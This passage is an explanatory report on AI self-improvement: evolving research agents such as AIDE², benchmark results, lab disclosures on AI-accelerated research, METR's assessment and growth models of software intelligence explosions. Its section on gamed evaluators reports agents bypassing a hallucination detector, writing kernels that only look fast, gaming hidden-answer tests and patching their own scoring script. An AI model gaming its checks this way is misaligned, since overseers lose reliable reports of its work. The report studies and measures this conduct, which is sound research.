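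In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the human-tuned agent's 0.749. The seven rewrites added an average of 0.011 each, and Srikanth and colleagues regard differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as within the noise, so one or two may have been kept by chance. In two more runs, the system kept two and four rewrites.

#### What the rewrites changed

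The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution. The final agent, version 85, spreads its effort over five strategies, such as "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite". It usually chooses among them with a rule called UCB1, which in its standard form picks the strategy with the highest value of

average score + √(2 ln N / n)

where N is the total number of attempts and n is the number with that strategy. Suppose that after 20 attempts one strategy has averaged 0.6 over 10 attempts and another 0.5 over two. Their values are 1.37 and 2.23, so the agent tries the second, about which it knows less. Every five steps, it also reworks the best solution so far under a different strategy.

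Version 85 also replaced the full history in its prompts with a short summary. By the end of a run, its prompts were 7 to 50 times shorter than the starting agent's, which left more money for experiments. But when the researchers replayed a rule meant to avoid picking solutions with lucky scores, they found that it had never changed a choice.

#### Tests on unseen tasks

Srikanth and colleagues then used four benchmarks that had played no part in the search. ALE-Bench consists of programming-contest problems, MLE-Bench of data-science competitions, and FML-Bench of research code. In WeatherBench 2, the agents improve a physics-based weather model, a kind of task that the search had not included at all. Higher scores are better:

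| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1,536 | 0.678 | 15.0% | 0.26 |
| Version 47 | 1,713 | 0.730 | 19.7% | 0.80 |
| Version 85 | 1,790 | 0.722 | 19.9% | 0.79 |
| Human-tuned agent | 1,511 | 0.708 | 19.6% | 0.40 |

Version 85 beats the human-tuned agent most clearly on ALE-Bench, where two years of tuning had brought no gain over the simplified starting agent. Its lead on weather is large but comes from three runs of one task. On the other two benchmarks, it leads by about one standard error or less.

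The new harness also made a cheap model competitive with an expensive one. On ALE-Bench, with a budget of $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 in version 85, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 in the starting agent. Some of the starting agent's runs stopped early because their prompts grew too long for the model. On MLE-Bench, Fable 5 did not measurably improve with the new harness.

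#### The levels Weco claims

Weco measures self-improvement on a ladder with four levels, which the Chinese technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, sets out:

- Level 0: AI can run the loop, but people improve the system faster.
- Level 1: self-improvement is a better investment than human research and development.
- Level 2: the improved agent is itself a better improver.
- Level 3: progress keeps accelerating on the same budget.

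Weco claims only Level 1, which it calls "Net Positive". According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), an account of Weco's July announcement, the company does not believe the current system is near an intelligence explosion.

Even the Level 1 claim needs some qualification, because the eight days of automated work relied on an outer agent that had taken two years to develop. Weco's engineers also had to build a product that customers could use and colleagues could maintain, whereas the evolved agents are complicated and hard to interpret.

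### How agents gamed their evaluators

Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, which wrote and rated its own rules of thumb, is an early example of a self-improving program gaming its evaluator. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) recounts that one rule earned a near-perfect rating by adding its name to the credits for other rules' discoveries. When researchers used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to reduce hallucinations (invented statements), it sometimes bypassed the detector instead.

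AIDE² uses hidden tests to make this harder. The research agent sees a public score while it works on a task, but the outer loop grades it on private data. About a quarter of the rewrites that the system graded and rejected had beaten the current best agent on the public score. A loop that relied on that score could have accepted them.

Srikanth and colleagues also measured gaming when agents wrote fast kernels for AI chips, a kind of task the search had not used. They counted a kernel as gamed if it looked faster in an isolated test but crashed or lost more than half of its speedup inside a real training program. The rate fell from 55 per cent for the starting agent to 32 per cent for version 85, compared with 39 per cent for the human-tuned agent.

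These percentages correspond to 21, 12 and 15 gamed kernels out of 38. The fall from 21 to 12 is substantial, but the gap of three between version 85 and the human-tuned agent could easily be chance. The researchers do not know which rewrites caused the fall. One possibility is the reminder version 85 adds to its prompts that a hidden test will score the model's solutions. The researchers also did not do a comparison run that selected agents on public scores, so the effect of hidden grading is uncertain.

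The outer agent also found that one of the hidden scoring scripts crashed whenever a single test case failed, and it wrote a patch that fixed the problem. The patch was harmless, but it shows that the research agent's code could affect the test that was grading it.

Hiding the answers does not always stop agents from gaming a test. In an experiment with automated researchers, Anthropic removed the correct answers from the agents' workspace and returned only scores, from a separate computer. The agents still gamed the test, and unlimited submissions made this worse, since every score reveals a little about the hidden answers. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around 10 over hundreds of hours of work.

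### Is the improved agent a better improver?

An agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at improving agents. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a fair test of the second ability. The researchers give the old and the new improver the same agent to work on and the same budget, and compare the results:

ΔG = (gain made by the new improver) − (gain made by the old improver)

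ΔG should exceed the variation between repeated runs. The new improver's own gain should also be positive, because otherwise it may only do less damage than the old one. High scores on research tasks do not settle the question. Huxiu makes this point about OpenAI's self-improvement index, which measures how well a model can contribute to AI research.

*From Grind to Grasp* points out that if an improvement of a given size takes 10 steps at first, at most nine successors in a row can each need fewer steps than the one before. A longer chain of gains must include larger improvements, not only faster ones.

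#### Comparisons with a fixed improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine's full run and its run with a fixed editor began with the same agent, but after the first edits they were working on different ones. The 11-point gap between them therefore reflects both the editors' skill and the quality of the agents they had to edit. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) concludes that such comparisons show the value of letting the improver change, but not that later improvers are better than earlier ones. The gap was smaller in *SelfSearch* (2026), another system for evolving coding agents, where fixing the improver lowered the average SWE-bench score by 1.7 points with a GPT model and 2.9 with DeepSeek.

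Zhang and colleagues argued that rewriting an agent is a coding task, so an agent that codes better should also be better at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* found that an agent's benchmark score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be, and proposed choosing parents by their descendants' scores instead.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made the improver editable, including the part that decides what to change, which people had designed and the original system could not alter. They evolved improvers on two tasks, reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and then used them to build agents that grade mathematics solutions. The improvers still worked well, and nearly all of the benefit came from them rather than from the accompanying task-solving code. This is good evidence that a search can find generally useful ways of improving agents, such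 as keeping a record of past results. *Hyperagents* does not claim to show that progress accelerates.

#### Tests from the same start

Weco ran the direct test, which it calls the ignition test, on AIDE². Version 47 and the human-tuned agent each took the outer role in three runs of 50 steps, and both started by improving version 47. The average final grade was 0.780 for version 47's runs and 0.782 for the human-tuned agent's. Version 47 got close to its final grade in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-tuned agent. Srikanth and colleagues called the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs, and more would have been too expensive.

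The benchmark may have hidden a difference, since the original eight-day run also ended near 0.78. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), by University of Cambridge researchers and their partners, describes this problem. Improvement slows or stops once an agent has learned everything that a fixed evaluator can distinguish, so the paper proposes improving the evaluator along with the agent.

Two other systems had positive results. STOP, an early system that applied a code-improving program to its own code, produced better improvers with GPT-4 but, as *Dalek* (2026) notes, worse ones with weaker models. In *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), the original improver and a rewritten one each worked on the same system with the same budget. The original added 4.9 points and the rewritten one 7.2, so ΔG was 2.3. By the fifth round, the total gain was 26.2 points with rewriting and 20.7 without.

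The MetaRSI comparison is the clearest public sign so far that an improved improver can do better than its predecessor. However, it comes from one system under one budget, and a better improver does not necessarily speed up progress. When six models went through three rounds of a related loop, the average gain shrank from 7.3 points in the first round to 2.8 in the second and 1.2 in the third.

Other results suggest caution about how much agents gain from evolving their harnesses. *Dalek* cites a comparison with equal budgets in which evolving the harness did not consistently beat giving the original agent more compute per task. In *RSI-Env*, stronger improvers did not consistently produce better agents, and gains on the target benchmark sometimes came with losses elsewhere.

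### Whether agents change the learning algorithm

Neither the Darwin Gödel Machine nor AIDE² changed the learning algorithm that trained its models. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can improve such algorithms.

The benchmark has ten research projects, each with its own learning algorithm. The algorithms include ones for preference optimisation and unlearning, the subjects of DiscoPOP and EvoMU. An agent has four hours on one B300 chip to change the code, guided by a test that takes little compute. The researchers then run the changed code from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the resulting model with an evaluator the agent can't access. They give the project's original code the same time limit.

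A score of 0.1 means the agent's version did as well as the original, and 1.0 means a perfect result. In one task, the agent must remove weights from a language model without making it much worse. One submission lowered the loss from 3.98 to 2.79, 30 per cent of the way to zero, so it scored 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37.

Chi and colleagues tested six systems, most of them at several levels of reasoning effort, in 290 attempts. The average score was 0.166, and the best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 attempts, the system produced either no usable result or one worse than the original algorithm. No people took the test, so these figures do not show how agents compare with people. A perfect result is impossible on some tasks, since no model can predict ordinary text with a loss of zero.

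Of the 263 agent submissions that Chi and colleagues could classify, 141 changed only things like training length, training settings or which saved version of the model to keep. The other 122 changed how the model learns, through its loss, update rule, training signal or data. Those 122 averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the first group. Stronger systems made changes of the second kind more often, so the difference does not show how much the changes helped.

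The highest scores came from a game-playing task. Several agents replaced the task's reinforcement-learning method with imitation, training the model to copy optimal moves. This raised the success rate from 17 to 100 per cent, but imitation works only where the agent can compute the optimal moves. Excluding this task, the averages were 0.182 and 0.128.

Raising the agents' reasoning effort from lowest to highest increased the share of submissions that changed how the model learns from 8 to 64 per cent, and the average score from 0.094 to 0.196. At low effort, the agents behaved much like autoresearch, Karpathy's setup for improving training code. Chi and colleagues cite a study in which autoresearch's edits resembled a search over settings and did worse than standard tuning software.

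## Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026: whether research has sped up

The agents in the previous section worked on small models, with short deadlines and modest budgets. Frontier laboratories have stronger agents, far more computing power and private records of how fast their models improve. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published part of those records. METR concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had until late 2025. OpenAI's figures show its models' pretraining loss falling several times faster than before. Researchers disagree about how much of either change AI caused.

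### What the laboratories disclosed

The most detailed figures on AI-assisted research come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Code merged per engineer per day, relative to 2024 | 1 (2024) | 8 (second quarter of 2026) |
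| Speedup of a small model's training code | About 3 times (May 2025) | About 52 times (April 2026) |
| Success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% (six months earlier) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Suggested a better next step than a researcher who went off course | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |

Anthropic runs the training-code test on every model it releases. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast. Claude Opus 4 fell short of that in May 2025, but less than a year later Claude Mythos Preview made the code 52 times as fast. That is 13 times the person's speedup, but almost three times as much progress on the logarithmic scale used for the speedrun (ln 52/ln 4 ≈ 2.9).

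The size of the speedup depends heavily on how slow the original code was, as Anthropic acknowledges. The nanoGPT speedrun took almost two years to reach a 31-fold speedup, so code that one model can make 52 times as fast must have had a lot of room for improvement. The rise from 3-fold to 52-fold on the same test is good evidence that the models got better at this kind of task, but it does not measure how much Anthropic's research sped up.

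The last row of the table concerns judgement. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestion was judged better only about 20 per cent of the time.

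Anthropic also gave a team of agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Results were scored on a scale where 0 is the weak model's own performance and 100 is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23 in about a week. The agents reached 97 after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-sized models.

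OpenAI's self-improvement index, like Anthropic's training-code test, measures a model's ability, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the company's research is moving faster. OpenAI has also published data on how much its researchers use AI. According to *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts (dprkay, 2026), one chart suggests that a researcher at the 90th percentile was using $7,500 worth of tokens a day by mid-August, about twice as much as five weeks earlier. If that figure is based on the prices customers pay, OpenAI's real cost may be much lower.

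### Why code counts and staff surveys are weak evidence

Anthropic calls the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". When code is easier to produce, people also use it for less valuable work. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic cites the fixes as work that would not otherwise have been done, so they did not save the company four years of labour. Writing code faster also created a new bottleneck, because people still had to review it.

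In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI, counting only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about 4 times as much. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the 4x figure would mean Anthropic's current situation is only as good for the company as one in which its technical staff had no AI but worked four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. The post describes a gain that large as very unlikely.

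In its February risk report, Anthropic used an earlier staff survey to argue that its models could not yet automate research. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence.

Controlled trials are more reliable but have become difficult to run. In a METR trial from February to June 2025, AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20 per cent. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) do not trust its results, for two reasons given in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to do any tasks without AI, which probably made the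 measured benefit too low. Some participants also ran several agents at once, so the researchers could not reliably measure the time they spent on each task.

Even an accurate measure of personal productivity would not show how fast Anthropic's models improve. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Suppose this is correct for half of the work that determines the pace of research, and the other half, such as waiting for training runs, takes as long as before. By Amdahl's law, research as a whole would be 1/(0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8 times as fast.

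### The August risk report

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic estimated that AI had made its research significantly faster overall, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, 2026). Anthropic was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure much further improvement.

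METR also read a private version of the report, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

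The difference mattered because Anthropic uses such estimates to decide when its models call for more caution. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

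METR published this review on 5 November together with a broader assessment of whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), though AI companies give it free access to their models.

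METR saw test scores for unreleased models but did not ask to use the models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and it removed most of the key evidence from the published report. METR was allowed to describe where the removals mattered, and it added that much of the removed evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the report's conclusions and acknowledged that the removals made them harder to check.

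#### How much faster

The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. A steady rise in the index corresponds to a constant doubling time for the length of tasks models can complete. If the index rises twice as fast, the doubling time halves.

METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025:

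| Estimate | New rate relative to the old |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analyses of the same models | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Judgement of most of the METR team | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95 per cent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range in the second row comes from changing other assumptions, especially about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the second row reflects the real uncertainty better than the first.

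METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

A single large improvement can also look like a lasting acceleration. Suppose the index normally rises by 15 points a year, and one unusually large model adds another 10. The index then rises 25 points that year, 1.7 times the normal rate. If nothing else changes, the total after two years is 40 points instead of 30, and the ratio falls to 1.3. Mythos Preview scored so much higher than earlier Claude models that some observers suspected a one-time jump of this kind.

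The scores of unreleased models continued to rise quickly after Mythos Preview, which is evidence against a single jump. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that including the latest of these scores raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A jump combined with faster progress is still possible, because when dprkay redrew METR's chart, a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fitted the data well.

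The result surprised many researchers. Mowshowitz notes that the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. However, METR's conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to check, and less is known about progress on open-ended work.

#### How much of it AI caused

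METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI. If Anthropic's current rate of progress is twice its old rate and the causes are additive, AI contributes 0.8 times the old rate, and without it Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times the old rate. If the current rate is instead 1.4 times the old one, the same share means AI contributes only 0.32 times the old rate.

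The baseline for these figures is an earlier period when Anthropic's staff already used AI. Anthropic's August estimate compared research with AI to research without it, so the two results are not directly comparable, even though both are close to 2.

Interviews suggest that AI helps partly by making experiments quicker to implement. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try many more. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was also confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute.

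Factors other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration when it began in late 2025. METR thought so, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. According to dprkay, two of the eleven researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured a different explanation, which Anthropic removed from the report, saying only that it was not AI.

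Another possibility is that Anthropic was catching up with a change OpenAI had made earlier. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained with large-scale reinforcement learning and write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, an ongoing series of posts, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that Anthropic's models show a similar doubling in their rate of improvement about a year later, and that neither company has sped up twice. Anthropic's speedup may therefore have had the same cause as OpenAI's.

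This explanation fits METR's view that AI was not the main cause in late 2025, but conflicts with METR's view that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. If Anthropic has only caught up, its rate of progress should stay about the same, as OpenAI's did after doubling, whereas if better models are speeding up the work on their successors, the rate should keep rising.

Benchmarks may also exaggerate the effect of reinforcement learning, because developers train their models on similar tasks. Epoch AI looked for the earlier acceleration in four measures and found none in WeirdML V2, a coding test that gives models five attempts and no external tools. Epoch AI suggested that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such tasks.

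### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

AECI scores depend on both pretraining and later reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss depends only on the former, so it measures progress in pretraining more directly. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports the loss of 13 models on code that the company had kept out of their training data. Pachocki wanted laboratories to use such figures to compare their models and agree on safety standards.

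GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these losses are equivalent to choosing among 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1 equally likely tokens.

Cotra and Denain estimated a sevenfold acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the data, with the slope changing in February 2026. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, and less than one year at the later rate of 0.156. The ratio depends on how the lines are drawn. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as 4 to 10.

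The earlier rate was unusually slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. At 0.022 a year, the loss fell by about 0.07 from late 2022 to February 2026, slightly less than the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. The sevenfold ratio therefore compares 2026 with a period in which OpenAI made almost no progress on this measure after the first few months.

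### Explanations for the faster fall

#### Research by AI

AI is unlikely to have started the change by finding better training methods or helping people find them sooner. The largest training runs take three to four months, so a model released around February 2026 probably used methods that OpenAI chose in 2025, when agents had trouble even reproducing known improvements to the nanoGPT speedrun. Later models could have benefited more from AI's help, because OpenAI trained them when agents were much stronger.

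Pachocki also expects the largest effects to come in the future. He thought it conceivable that pretraining would see an avalanche of fundamental advances as soon as 2027, similar to the recent run of AI results in mathematics.

#### Two years of human work

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that does not need AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If researchers kept finding improvements but OpenAI had no successful large model to put them in, the loss would have stayed flat for two years and then dropped suddenly, even though research had gone at a constant pace.

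#### Larger training runs after a stall

According to gw, it is widely known that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. Its computing power grew in the meantime, so once it solved the problem, it could quickly make its training runs much larger.

To estimate how large this effect could be, suppose loss is proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05, a typical value in research on how models scale. Ten times as much computing power then multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89, reducing it from 0.91 to 0.81. This improvement would appear gradually if a company increased its computing power tenfold over three years, but all in one model if the company waited and made the whole increase at once.

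gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, which would leave time for one or more larger training runs after Spud, perhaps overlapping. gw does not claim that this explanation is certain, but thinks it should be preferred unless another is better, and criticises METR for leaving it out. This explanation is consistent with the flat loss before 2026, which research by AI does not explain.

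#### Measurement artefacts

The loss is an average per token, so it depends on how a model's tokeniser divides text into tokens. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 100. If the tokeniser divides the passage into 100 tokens, the loss per token is 1.0. If a new tokeniser divides it into only 90, the loss per token rises to 1.11, although the model predicts the passage as well as before.

OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. If they do not, and the new tokeniser uses fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, the 2024 and 2025 models were better relative to GPT-4 than the figures suggest. Part of their apparent lack of progress would then be due to the tokeniser change, and the acceleration would be smaller than sevenfold. But the change came about two years too early to explain the fall in 2026.

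The philosopher Toby Ord also worried that the shape of the curve might come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubted this but considered it possible, noting that OpenAI admitted it had only a small amount of held-out data. Results on a small sample of one company's code may also not reflect how well the models predict other text.

### Anthropic's loss curve

Data from a second company, Anthropic, can help to separate these explanations. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December by Anthropic's chief science officer, shows the company's pretraining loss over time. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, though the change is less clear than at OpenAI. One reason may be that Anthropic's loss was still falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had been fairly flat.

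This comparison supports the view that much of OpenAI's acceleration was recovery from a stall. Anthropic, which had not stalled, shows a weaker acceleration, as we would expect if OpenAI had been saving up improvements. OpenAI's recovery does not explain why Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster. AI's help with research, larger training runs or other improvements could have contributed.

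The comparison covers only the shapes of the two curves. The companies measured loss on different text, so the same loss does not mean the same ability.

### Why capability indices show no matching break

If better pretraining makes models more capable, a sudden improvement in pretraining should also show up in tests of their abilities. METR looked for this in its own MCI index, which covers the models that Kinniment and colleagues evaluated in November, and in Epoch's ECI. Neither index's trend changed when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster.

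In a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, three METR researchers suggested an explanation. A model's score depends on how well it predicts text and on how well it uses a long answer, for example by working step by step and correcting its mistakes. Benchmarks usually let models write as much as they need, while pretraining loss does not measure this second ability.

GPT-4o and o3, an early reasoning model, had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149 (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll, Kaplan observed more generally that reinforcement learning had brought large gains on Epoch's index with almost no change in loss.

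OpenAI may therefore have relied on reasoning for most of its progress in 2024 and 2025, and on pretraining for a larger share of it in 2026. The indices could then have kept rising at a similar rate even though the loss changed pace sharply. The sevenfold change would reflect a shift in the source of progress more than a change in its overall speed.

METR presented this as a hypothesis, in a format it reviews less thoroughly than its full reports. For the explanation to hold, gains from reasoning must have slowed at about the time gains from pretraining grew, which would be something of a coincidence. An index may also be slow to show an acceleration. dprkay suggests capability indices may tend to form straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models.

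The indices show no break, which makes it harder to use OpenAI's loss figures as independent support for METR's finding about Anthropic. This does not contradict the finding, which concerned one company and a change that began in October 2025.

### Data that would separate the explanations

The explanations lead to different expectations about how efficiently models learn and what should happen next:

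| Explanation | Loss reached with the same computing power | Loss of future models |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up research | Falls faster than before, because of recently discovered methods | Keeps falling fast, or falls faster still |
| Two years of human work arrived at once | Drops sharply once, because of methods from 2024 and 2025 | Returns to a slower pace |
| Larger runs after a stall | Falls no faster than before | Slows once the runs have caught up with the available computing power |
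| Measurement artefact | Shows a weaker change, or none, on other text | Depends on the text and tokeniser |

The most useful figure would be the computing power used to train each of OpenAI's 13 models, which would let researchers separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs. A laboratory could also train small models with its methods from each year from 2023 to 2026, using the same computing power for each model. This would measure algorithmic progress directly, though some methods work better in small models than in large ones, as the tests of Lion and Muon showed. Reporting the loss per character on several kinds of public text would remove the effect of the tokeniser.

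Separating AI's contribution from people's is harder. A laboratory would need to record when someone first proposed each important method, how much an agent contributed to it, and how much it improved the final model. Knowing when staff got access to each internal model would also help, since an agent can't have contributed to an improvement made before it existed. dprkay guesses that better methods take three to six months longer to show up in pretraining than in later training, so a strong agent introduced in spring 2026 might not affect the loss until autumn or winter.

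METR has seen some data of this kind for Anthropic. According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the company shared metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, and its own analyses of how much AI had sped up its work.

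## Whether better AI would make AI research accelerate

Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as they were until late 2025. That pace could level off, or keep rising as each model helps build a better one. Researchers study this question with growth models from economics, in which the answer depends mainly on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Current estimates are close to the dividing line between speeding up and slowing down, and too uncertain to show which side AI research is on.

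### The basic feedback model

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson describe a simple version of the feedback. They suppose that AI can do everything human AI researchers do and that the supply of chips stays fixed. Further progress must then come from software, meaning everything except hardware, including learning algorithms, training data and prompts.

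Their example measures research in papers. One AI system writes one paper a month, and the findings in the first two papers halve the computing power each system needs, so after two months the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, two systems need 3 months and then four systems need 4.5 months, so progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1. The total never passes 8 months, however many doublings there are, so the model predicts infinite progress in a finite time. In reality, physical limits would eventually stop it.

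The general version has two quantities. S is software efficiency, measured by how much research work the fixed supply of chips can do. E is all the research effort so far. The returns to research, r, are the number of times S doubles for each doubling of E, so with suitable units

S = E^r

To double S, researchers must multiply E by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But the AI systems do the research, and after each doubling there is twice as much AI labour. Each doubling therefore takes

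2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 30 days, the model gives these results:

| Returns, r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling | Ten doublings (a 1,024-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 98 days | 1,605 days |
| 1 | 1 | 30 days | 300 days |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 19 days | 188 days |
| 3 | 0.63 | 5 days | 80 days |

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Even if progress is slowing down, it can still be fast for a while. At r = 0.7, the first five doublings take 296 days, so software becomes 32 times as efficient in less than a year. Eth and Davidson guess that this gain is similar to a year of recent progress at the frontier from all sources, including more and better chips.

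### Estimates of the returns to research

People have done nearly all AI research so far, so researchers estimate r from past human research, dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For example, the median improvement for algorithms in general was 28 per cent a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers grew by about 7 per cent a year, which gives an r of 4. Eth and Davidson put little trust in this figure because the number of programmers is a crude measure of research on algorithms.

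They rely more on estimates from Epoch AI for particular fields:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Logic-puzzle solvers | 3.5 |

Image recognition has the best data, but even there the plausible range runs from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in the field, whose average ability may have changed over time.

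These figures also describe a different situation from the one in the model. They mostly measure savings in training, while the model needs the growth in useful research labour, and they come from years when researchers had more computing power every year. In a second Forethought report, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden therefore adjusted the image-recognition estimate in several steps:

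| Reason for the adjustment | r after it |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompts and harnesses bring further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer find easy improvements at new scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Earlier AI systems and people will already have found many improvements | 1.2 |

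The result is sensitive to the first adjustment, which multiplies r by 2. That figure is a compromise between the 1.7 suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 gives a final r of 1.0, which is the dividing line, and using 2.5 gives 1.5. Davidson and Houlden allow for this by using a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r.

### Where algorithmic progress came from

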